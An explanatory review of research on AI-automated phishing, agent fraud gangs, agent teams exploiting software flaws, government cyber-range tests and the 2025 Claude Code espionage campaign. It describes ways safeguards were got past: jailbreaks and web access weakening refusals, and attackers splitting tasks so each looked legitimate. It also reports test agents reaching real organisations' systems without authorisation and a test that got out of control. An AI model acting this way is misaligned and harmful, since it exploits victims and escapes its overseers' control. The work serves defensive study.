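The most quoted number in the field comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers waited until the trial was over to mention phishing or disclose that they had recorded clicks. A university ethics board had approved this deception.

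Each volunteer was randomly assigned to one of four groups. In the control group, which received an adapted spam email, 12% clicked on the link. In the second group, which received an email written by human experts, 54% clicked. The third group received fully automated emails. An agent running on GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on the resulting profile. In this group, 54% also clicked. In the fourth group, where a person helped the AI system, 56% clicked.

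Each group had only about 25 people, so a single click changes a rate by four percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the automated emails' 54% click rate is roughly 35% to 71%. The gap between the AI emails and the spam is too large to be due to chance, but the tie with the experts is much less certain. A trial of this size might have produced similar rates even if the AI system were 20 points better or worse than the experts.

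The comparison with the experts was also uneven. The experts wrote one good email for their whole group of recipients, while the AI system researched each recipient and wrote individual emails. The trial therefore did not test how well experts would have done with the same information about each person. The volunteers were expecting emails matched to their interests, which probably made them more likely to click than employees who had not volunteered for a study.

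Heiding and colleagues published the trial again in a journal in February 2026, as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. It reports the same click rates from the same participants, so it is not a replication. The models tested date from 2024.

### How the figure spread

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) released its annual *Digital Defense Report*. One of its headline statistics was a 54% click rate for "AI-automated phishing emails", 4.5 times the rate for standard attempts. News outlets repeated the number, often as if Microsoft had observed it in real attacks.

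Microsoft's figure is almost certainly not independent of the 2024 trial. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* quotes Microsoft's report as comparing 54% with 12%, exactly the trial's rates for the automated emails and the spam. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* cites the report's claim that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, which Heiding and colleagues had also made. The trial appeared in December 2024, within the report's period of July 2024 to June 2025, as given in Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). This evidence is circumstantial, but two separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree on all three numbers.

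The claim also changed as it was repeated. People in the trial fell for personalised AI emails 4.5 times as often as for a piece of generic spam. PC Gamer's headline instead compared AI phishing with "human ones", although the human experts in the trial did exactly as well as the AI. Heiding and colleagues' paper applies the "50 times" figure to profit from large campaigns, while Kao and the other researchers, in a summary for the online forum LessWrong, describe a cut in costs of up to 50 times.

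### Older volunteers

A later trial by two of the same researchers produced much lower click rates. For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) recruited 108 older people through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The volunteers consented to a behavioural study on emails, and each received one to three AI-written messages. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link, a rate of about 4.5% across the 268 emails.

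The paper calls these people "compromised", but they had only opened a link to a page explaining the study. No group received human-written emails, so the trial can't show whether AI made any difference. Heiding and Lermen think that taking part in a study on emails, and receiving several within days, may have made people more careful than usual. The contrast with 54% is a reason not to treat any click rate as a property of AI, because the rate also depends on the recipients, what they expect and how closely the email fits them.

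The researchers also sent six models 40 requests each to test how readily they would write such emails. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 complied least. The other four each complied with at least 70% of the requests in one or more of the four styles tested.

### Surveys of what people say they would do

*When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) examined whether web access makes an agent better at phishing. Sixty people from 25 organisations, just over half of them academics, agreed to let AI systems look them up and write emails to them. They then judged seven such emails in a survey. Nobody received a phishing email in their inbox, so the paper's "click rates" are the shares of people who said they would click.

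Web search raised this share from 10% to 20% for GPT-4o and from 21.7% to 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a sample of 60, those gains amount to six and three people. The highest rate for any of the seven emails was 46.67%, which the paper's abstract wrongly presents as an increase. Kim and colleagues included no human-written emails. They compared their results with an earlier trial in which 26.6% of people clicked on expert-written emails, but acknowledged that the methods and participants differed too much for a direct comparison.

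Web access helped partly because the emails contained more accurate details about the recipient. It helped less when there was little to find. Up to 40.7% of the participants outside academia said that nothing in an email written with web search matched them, compared with at most 12.1% of the academics. Trials on university staff may therefore overstate how well automated research works on other people.

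Two studies also measure people's judgement instead of their behaviour. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated AI-written emails for suspiciousness and another rated real phishing emails, with harmless messages mixed in for both. The researchers did not test the emails on their intended targets for ethical reasons. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) knew they were rating simulated phishing, written with four different amounts of information about a person's work. This design can help explain why an email seems believable, but it can't show how many people would click on it during a working day.

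### The 2026 trial with 7,741 university employees

The largest trial of personalised AI phishing took place at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, added the trial to the university's compulsory phishing training, which covered 7,741 employees. The employees did not consent individually and could not opt out. The university's administration, staff council and data protection officers approved the design, and the researchers counted clicks anonymously. All employees were warned that test emails would arrive in the coming weeks.

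The researchers found public information about 4,010 employees and randomly assigned them to receive personalised or generic emails. Small open-weight models wrote most of the personalised ones, and a senior security researcher wrote 100 by hand, with seven minutes for each. The other 3,731 employees received only generic emails.

| Email | Recipients | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
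| Personalised, by AI | With public information | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised, by hand | With public information | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | With public information | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, by hand | With public information | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, by AI | Without public information | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| Generic, by hand | Without public information | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

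The rates in the table are shares of delivered emails, but the 10.0% that Czybik and colleagues report for the personalised AI emails is a share of all emails sent.

The researchers conclude that AI personalisation increases the click rate by a factor of 2.74. That factor compares all personalised emails, including the very successful handwritten ones, with all generic emails. It also compares different kinds of people, since 85% of the delivered generic emails went to employees with no public information about them, who clicked less often. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the trial, gives a factor of 2.4.

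A fairer comparison uses only employees with public information about them. Of these, 5.9% (32 of 547) clicked on a generic email, compared with 10.4% for the personalised AI emails. AI personalisation therefore raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.5). This is a real effect on a large and wary group, but clearly smaller than a tripling.

The human writer did more than twice as well as the AI system, unlike in 2024. One likely reason is that this writer had the same information about each recipient as the models did, whereas the experts in 2024 wrote a single email for everyone. The models were also weak for their time, because Czybik and colleagues chose ones that an attacker could run privately. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles, so a stronger model might close the gap. A single specialist wrote the human emails, and less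 experienced phishers might do worse.

Employees with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalised AI emails, about half the rate of other employees. They were hardly more cautious about generic emails, so general caution explains little of the difference. The researchers found that the models wrote vaguer emails when given long profiles.

Czybik and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound because the employees had received training and a warning. Other features of the trial favoured the attacker. The university let the emails bypass its spam filter, although the filter flagged only one in 3,949 when the researchers tested it on them. The researchers also note that defenders could have blocked the reused sender names once they noticed the campaign.

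AI models may detect phishing better than that filter. In the 2024 work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of 18.

### Which jobs agents take over, and at what cost

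A spear phishing campaign involves researching the targets, writing and sending the emails, and following up. Heiding and colleagues' system did part of each step. Its agent built accurate and useful profiles for 88% of the volunteers, helped by the affiliations they had supplied. Software then generated and sent the emails and recorded who clicked, so that later emails could draw on the results. People still wrote the instructions for the models.

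Automation saves the most effort in researching the targets. In the Braunschweig trial, this research took up five of the seven minutes the human writer spent on each email. The AI system researched and wrote each email in about 45 seconds and could work on many in parallel. Producing 4,010 emails cost about $120 in searches and rented computing, or 3 cents each. Kim and colleagues, using commercial models at 2024 prices, put the cost at less than 4 cents per email.

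At 3 cents per email and a click rate of 10.4%, the AI emails cost about 29 cents per click. The human writer, whose emails had a click rate of 24.2%, spent about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. The lower success rate of the AI emails therefore matters little to an attacker who wants to reach thousands of people. The saving over generic phishing is less clear, because sending a generic email to one more person costs almost nothing. Among the employees with public information, personalising the 3,177 delivered emails produced roughly 144 more clicks than generic emails would have, at about 66 cents per extra click.

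The trials support the claim that automation makes personalised phishing cheap, but they provide weaker evidence that it is profitable. People who click a link may not go on to enter a password, and a stolen password may be of little use if the login also requires a second proof of identity. The 3-cent figure also excludes the cost of building the system and of turning access into money. The "50 times" figure comes from an economic analysis, not from observed criminal income, and Heiding and colleagues apply it only after attackers have recovered their development costs.

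Refusals added little to the cost of phishing. The models in the 2024 trial never refused to research a person, a request that looks harmless by itself, like most parts in the experiments on split tasks. Kim and colleagues found that web access could weaken refusals even when the purpose of the email stayed the same. Without web access, all three of their models refused to write emails that asked for login details or money. With it, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote emails in most of the conditions tested, while Gemini 1.5 Flash still refused every time.

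Follow-up is the least tested part of AI-written phishing, and no agent in these trials answered a recipient who wrote back. Heiding and Lermen expect follow-up to become important because a model can keep up a friendly correspondence for weeks with any number of people at once.

### Whether several agents do better than one

None of these trials compared a team of agents with a single agent. The Braunschweig system passed each job through three models in a fixed order, a simple division of labour, but no group received emails that one model had produced from start to finish. Maroni (2026), in a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, built a multi-agent system for personalised phishing and asked whether automating the process makes attacks more effective, not whether several agents outperform one.

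The closest evidence is a simulation of fraud on a social network. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 100 agents play ordinary users and ten play members of a fraud gang. The gang's shared goal was to get as many users as possible to transfer money. Its members could post, comment and send private messages, and decided for themselves whether to cooperate. There were 28 types of scam, from fake investments to fake charities. The scams began with a public post, moved to private conversation and ended with a request for payment.

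Ren and colleagues measured success in two ways:

- population rate = ordinary users defrauded ÷ all ordinary users
- conversation rate = private conversations that ended in fraud ÷ all private conversations between gang members and ordinary users

Gangs with similar success rates in private conversations can defraud very different shares of users. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.0% of private conversations ended in fraud and 17% of users lost money. With DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, the figures were 60.2% and 41%. DeepSeek-R1's agents kept the scams in view by posting and commenting far more than those of most other models, and they supported one another's posts. Refusals were rare, and only the largest Llama model refused often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 0.3% of the time.

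The researchers tested the effect of cooperation by removing the DeepSeek-R1 gang's private channel for sharing information and plans. The population rate fell from 41% to 17% and the conversation rate from 60.2% to 35.0%. Both conditions had ten fraudsters, so the result shows that coordination helped them, but not whether a gang does better than a lone fraudster with the same resources.

The victims were also language models, and how often they were defrauded depended on which model played them. When DeepSeek-V3 controlled the fraudsters, they defrauded 11% of users played by a mid-sized Qwen model but only 1% of those played by another copy of DeepSeek-V3. Fraudsters also made up one in eleven accounts, and the population rate dropped to 1.4% when they made up one in 51. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how many people such a group would defraud. The effect of long conversations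 may be more general. DeepSeek-R1's conversation rate was 10.8% with a limit of five rounds and 60.2% with a limit of 40. An agent can easily keep a conversation going, whereas a human fraudster has to spend working hours on it.

Ren and colleagues tried three countermeasures against a gang run by DeepSeek-V3.

| Countermeasure | Population rate, before and after | Conversation rate, before and after |
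|---|---|---|
| Warning labels on posts and in private chats | 15% → 10% | 45.8% → 50.0% |
| A monitoring agent that bans suspicious accounts | 15% → 3% | 45.8% → 6.7% |
| All ordinary users share warnings with one another | 15% → 2% | 45.8% → 12.5% |

The benefit of warning labels is doubtful. The paper reports population rates of 11%, 12% and 15% for what appears to be the same gang without any countermeasure, so a fall from 15% to 10% could be largely due to chance. The falls to 3% and 2% are much larger than that variation. Banning also worked against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cutting the population rate from 10% to 2%. The monitoring agent, which saw only public activity, caught 74.5% of DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters and banned no ordinary users. Sharing warnings worked nearly as well when only half of the users took part.

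Both successful measures use information from many posts or users, whereas a label warns about one message at a time. On a real network, however, a banned fraudster can open another account, and people who have lost money are often too embarrassed to tell anyone.

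## Experiments with teams of agents that exploit software flaws

An exploit either gets into a system or fails, so researchers can compare one agent with a team without recruiting people to deceive. The team did better in an early comparison. Later work suggests that much of a team's advantage comes from making more attempts, and that better models have improved agents' hacking more than teamwork has.

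### The 2024 study of specialist agents

In early 2024, agents were much better at exploiting a flaw they had been told about than at finding one. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested a single GPT-4 agent on 15 published flaws in real software. The agent exploited 87% of them when given a description of each, but only 7% (one flaw) without one.

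Several of the same researchers then tried to close this gap by dividing the work among agents, in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024). They thought that single agents failed because their context filled up quickly and because, after starting on one kind of attack, they had difficulty going back to try another. In the team, a lead agent explored a website and decided what to try and where. A manager agent then chose among specialists in particular kinds of flaw, and could send a specialist back with fuller instructions after a failed attempt.

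The test covered 14 publicly known flaws in web software. They were newer than GPT-4's training data, and the researchers made sure that the agents did not look them up, so "zero-day" in the paper's title means only that the agents did not know of the flaws. The agents attacked copies of the software in an isolated environment, where no security team could respond. People helped by choosing background documents for each specialist agent and supplying details such as user accounts.

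The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five tries and succeeded on 18% of individual tries. These rates were 2.0 and 4.3 times those of a single GPT-4 agent that also had no description of the flaws. A single agent that did have the description exploited up to 1.8 times as many flaws as the team. Two conventional scanning programs exploited none of the flaws, and the same team also exploited none when it ran on open-weight models.

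The team exploited six flaws and the single agent three, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap is wider when individual tries are counted, but repeated tries at the same flaw are weaker evidence than tries at different flaws. The specialists also had documents and tools selected for their kind of flaw, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work.

Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what mattered. Without the documents, the share of flaws exploited within five tries fell by 20%. With general-purpose agents in place of the specialists, it fell by half, to the single agent's level. When the researchers called the specialists at random, without a lead agent, the share was a sixth of the full system's, or about one flaw, which is fewer than the single agent exploited. Adding agents was therefore not enough by itself, and most of the benefit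 depended on a lead agent that sent the right specialist to the right place.

### A comparison with the same tools and prompts

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* is the most careful comparison so far of single agents and teams. David and Gervais (2026) tested one agent and four kinds of team with the same prompts, tools and limits on each run. The targets were ten small web services and ten small compiled programs, each with one deliberate flaw. Agents could read the source code in half of the 600 runs and had to work from outside in the other half. A run counted as a success only if a separate program confirmed that the exploit worked.

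| Arrangement | Success, all runs | Source code visible | Source code hidden | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | 68.3% | 33.3% | $0.058 |
| Three independent agents | 64.2% | 75.0% | 53.3% | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote | 45.8% | 66.7% | 25.0% | $0.212 |
| Lead agent with specialists | 36.7% | 53.3% | 20.0% | $0.115 |
| Lead agent with a second, parallel branch | 51.7% | 71.7% | 31.7% | $0.155 |

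In the best team, three agents attacked the same target without dividing the work or communicating, and the system kept the best result. Running one agent three times would be much the same. Each run cost 9.2 cents, compared with 2.9 cents for the single agent. Each additional success cost about 46 cents, eight times the single agent's average cost per success.

Three agents that each succeed 50.8% of the time together succeeded in 64.2% of runs. The rate would have been 1 − (1 − 0.508)³, or 88%, if every target were equally hard and the tries were independent, but extra tries make no difference on targets that an agent always or never solves. On four of the compiled programs, no arrangement of agents produced a working exploit, although the agents often named the right kind of flaw. Extra tries raised success by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 33.3) when the source code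 was hidden, compared with 6.7 points (0 to 15) when agents could read it.

The team with a lead agent and specialists did worst, which seems to contradict the 2024 result. It probably did poorly because it tried only the first flaw on the lead agent's list of suspected flaws, while the single agent worked down its list until something succeeded. In the 2024 team, the manager could change course after a failure. A lead agent that can revise its plan may therefore do considerably better.

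The targets may also have been too small to need a team. Each program had between 15 and 44 lines of code, so a single agent could examine all of it at once. David and Gervais ran 60 more tests on two programs with more than 10,000 lines each, but considered two targets too few to change their conclusions. They also cite two studies from outside security, in which Xu and colleagues found that a strong single agent can match many teams whose members all use the same model, and Tran and Kiela found that some advantages of teams disappear when the single agent and the team are allowed the same amount of reasoning.

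### Longer attacks on test networks

Exploiting one flaw is only part of an attack. To test the rest, evaluators use cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to move from one computer to another and combine several techniques. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models attempted a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

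Each doubling of computing power added about the same amount of progress, and AISI saw no sign of a limit. A team could therefore outperform a single agent on such a range just by using more computing power. AISI compared models and amounts of computing power, and did not set out to measure teamwork.

By May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the company range in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the company range in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these figures and describes the networks as small and undefended. The agents also started with access to the network, so they didn't have to break in.

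AISI also estimates the length of the security tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI used a simple agent scaffold and a fixed token limit throughout to keep the results comparable, so the improvement must have come mainly from the models rather than from elaborate teamwork. AISI notes that both restrictions lead it to underestimate what the models could do, so a better scaffold, including a team, might have achieved more.

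### The Zero Energy range

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path deliberately left for the model to find, and it followed many recommended security practices. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's two newest flagship models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

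Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, which would still be a very large change from zero.

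AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) examined the models with their cyber safeguards off, though OpenAI kept the safeguards on for ordinary users. The results therefore measure the models' skill, not how often they refuse requests. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, the company reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The main comparison on Zero Energy was between models, so it does not show whether a team of agents would have finished sooner or at lower cost.

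### Developers' own tests

The documents developers publish with new models also compare each model mainly with its predecessors. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the hacking skill of Claude Opus 5 to general improvement, since it had not trained the model specifically for security work. Opus 5 was better than earlier Opus models at finding flaws but well behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, describes their overall cyber skills as the strongest of any model the company had released. In November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better still at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

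Some of these tests have become too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which Anthropic also uses. Once a model gets a perfect score, the test can't show whether a later model or a team of agents would do better.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, used harder tasks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither solved any tasks at the highest level, "Elite". On a separate test of complete attacks, which requires planning and recovery from failures, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. In a third set of 22 narrower tasks, covering network attacks, software flaws and evasion, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once.

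These results bear on OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch, and AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. In a team of agents, the lead agent turns a general goal into a plan, so a model that meets the second condition can do that job itself.

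### What a laboratory success leaves out

Zero Energy was well secured, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching it during the test and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. On a real network, defenders may notice an intruder within 15 hours, then disconnect computers or change passwords. AISI acknowledged in May that it could not tell from its evidence how these skills would carry over to defended systems, and said it planned to add active defences to its tests.

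Detection also changes the value of repeated tries. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share *s* of its tries, and each failed try has a chance *d* of alerting a defender who then locks it out for good. If the agent can keep trying until one or the other happens, its chance of getting in is

*s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*).

At the 2024 team's success rate of 18% per try, an attacker that keeps trying has about a 69% chance of succeeding before being detected if one failure in ten raises the alarm, and about a 31% chance if half of them do. Without a defender, it would eventually succeed. The calculation assumes that all targets are equally hard, which they aren't, but it shows why results from undefended targets can mislead. The three independent agents in David and Gervais's experiment did better because they tried more often, and detection would reduce that advantage.

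Real attackers also have to choose which systems to search for flaws. Every target in the two comparisons of teams had a known exploitable flaw, but an agent on an unfamiliar network may spend hours on a system that has none. *CTFExplorer* (2026) argues that most tests present one target at a time, so agents don't have to choose between targets. It places 40 vulnerable web services in one environment, where a team of agents explores in parallel and shares what it learns. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) similarly argues that common benchmarks leave out much of the complexity of real systems.

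Mistakes have minor consequences in a laboratory, where researchers can restart a target after an agent crashes it and a failed run wastes only computing time. An attacker who crashes a company's server, however, draws attention to the break-in and may leave evidence for the police.

Many real systems are less secure than Zero Energy, though, and agents have already broken into some of them by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems in the summer of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of these cases involved basic methods, such as reusing exposed passwords. In November,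 the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses real attackers exploited in the recent AI-assisted attacks were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An agent may therefore need much less skill to harm a poorly protected organisation than to solve the hardest range.

### Whether stronger models still need a team

The 2024 team made up for two weaknesses of GPT-4, its limited context and its difficulty in changing course. These weaknesses are much smaller in the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra planned for many hours on Zero Energy and revised its approach as it went. Whether an attack can succeed at all therefore probably depends less on using a team than it did in 2024. Among models of similar ability, the arrangement of agents can still matter more than the choice of model. In David and Gervais's experiment, success rates ranged from 47.5% to 52.0% across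 the three models but from 36.7% to 64.2% across the five arrangements.

Teams probably remain useful for speed and breadth. Agents can easily divide a search for flaws in hundreds of programs because they don't need one another's results. A break-in is harder to divide because each step depends on access gained in the previous one, but sharing partial results can still help. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, in a July 2026 security test that got out of control, OpenAI agents that pooled their work reached milestones they could not have reached alone. This was an incident, not an experiment, so it can't show what fewer agents would have achieved with the same computing budget.

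A better model can also provide some of the speed that people might otherwise seek from a team. The median time on Zero Energy fell by nearly two-thirds between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. To measure how much a team adds, researchers would need to run the newest models alone and in teams on the same defended network, with equal budgets.

If one agent can carry out a whole attack, an attacker has less need to split the work among specialized agents. The remaining reasons to split it are to attack more targets at once and to hide the goal from models that would refuse to help.

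## The espionage campaign that used Claude Code in 2025

In September 2025, hackers used a team of AI agents to attack about 30 organisations, and divided the work in a way that hid its purpose. The agents ran on Claude Code, an Anthropic product in which a Claude model writes and runs code. Anthropic disclosed the case that November in a report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and a shorter post with the same title. Anthropic described the hackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled them GTG-1002. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see what the group did with Claude but little of what it did elsewhere.

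Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Some accounts may therefore have been active for more than three weeks before Anthropic banned them.

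The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, without giving an exact number or naming the victims. Press coverage sometimes confused the organisations targeted with those breached. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by describing a breach of at least 30 organisations. The hackers had accounts and used them for a forbidden purpose. They did not break into Anthropic itself, so this was misuse rather than hijacking.

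### How people and agents divided the work

The hackers first built an attack framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and a lead instance of Claude broke the attack into technical tasks and assigned them to other instances of Claude, which acted as sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The framework kept the work on each target separate, so the agents could pursue several targets at once and resume work days later.

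It is unclear how much of the coordination Claude did. In one passage of its full report, Anthropic says Claude split up the attacks. In the next paragraph, it says Claude carried out specific actions while the framework's "orchestration logic" tracked progress, moved the attack from stage to stage and collected results. That logic could have been a Claude instance with the whole plan in its context, ordinary software written by the hackers, or a mixture. Which it was affects what the case can show about refusals, because ordinary software cannot refuse.

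People made the main decisions. They approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials to get further into a network, and the choice of which data to take. In its public post, Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions. In one example from the full report, the agents worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing their findings and approving the next stage.

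According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later analysis by Anthropic staff, a person also directed the final transfer of stolen data to the attackers' machine. This is a slightly larger human role than in the 2025 post, which described the data theft as needing "minimal human supervision".

Building the framework also took human work. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that the hackers ran the campaign "literally with the click of a button", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. He told CyberScoop that this followed a long human effort, and that building the framework was the hardest part of the system.

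The group wrote little of its own hacking software and mostly connected Claude to open-source tools that security testers already use. Anthropic concluded that less experienced and poorer groups might now be able to run attacks on this scale. The case alone is weak support for that conclusion, because GTG-1002 was well resourced and had the skill to build the framework. Better support came from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

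### Where the 80% to 90% estimate comes from

Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work in the campaign. In its full report, it based this estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity. At the busiest times there were thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person giving instructions one by one. Claude also took in much more data than it wrote out, so Anthropic inferred that it was sorting through stolen information rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

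These observations are good evidence that the hackers had automated much of the operation, but weaker evidence for a particular percentage, because the report contains no formula and the result depends on what one counts. Anthropic described the figure in several ways. In the full report it is a share of "tactical work", with people contributing 10% to 20% of "total effort". In the public post it is a share of the whole campaign. In Graham's written testimony it is a share of tasks, and in the remaining tasks people reviewed Claude's output and directed the models.

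Two examples in the full report show how much the choice of measure matters. In the first, the agents worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the second, the agents worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. Taking the middle of each range, the AI share of the working time is:

- first example: 150 ÷ (150 + 6) ≈ 96%
- second example: 240 ÷ (240 + 12.5) ≈ 95%

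Both results are above Anthropic's range, so the company must have counted something other than time, or included human work that these examples leave out. Counting individual actions would probably give AI an even larger share, since each human decision covered many automated steps.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how the group used Claude. It could not measure the time spent building the framework or anything the operators did with other tools. It also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams after the first intrusions, and those teams' work would not appear in the records of Claude's use either. Counting the missing human work would lower the AI share, so the estimate is best read as the AI share of only the hands-on work that ran through Claude.

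Graham also gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator. This hypothetical comparison suggests how much labour the group saved, but not whether ten people would have broken into more or fewer organisations.

Anthropic's public post first gave the speed of the attack as "thousands of requests per second". The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. Two requests per second would be 7,200 an hour, whereas the original wording implied millions. The press report in the AI Incident Database still has the uncorrected figure. The correction doesn't undermine the case for automation, because even a few requests per second are too many for a person. But ordinary scanning software is also faster than any person, so speed alone isn't enough to determine how many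 of the decisions the model made.

### How autonomous the campaign was

Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "without substantial human intervention". Klein was more cautious, telling CyberScoop it was the most autonomous misuse the company had seen but "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security, which called Graham to testify, called it "AI-assisted, partially autonomous" in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

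These descriptions are less contradictory than they sound. CyberScoop emphasised that people reviewed Claude's work at every stage, and Klein confirmed that Claude did not start testing a target's systems until a person had looked at its list of them. But within a stage, the agents could take many actions without human approval. A person who approves five transitions between stages has real control over an attack's direction but may do very little of the work.

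The campaign also went further than the misuse Anthropic had seen earlier that year. In March 2025, according to Klein, attackers copied text to and from a chatbot while trying to write malicious software or phishing messages. In a case Anthropic published that summer, an attacker used Claude during real intrusions, but people still directed the operations closely.

Some security researchers doubted that any model could work so independently. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users got flattery, refusals and nonsense. This misreads the estimate, which is about how much of the work the AI did, not how often it did the work well. Anthropic also reported that Claude often produced false results,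 which fits Tentler's experience. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also questions AI's reliability, but accepts that many tasks in a break-in are similar enough to programming for Claude Code to handle.

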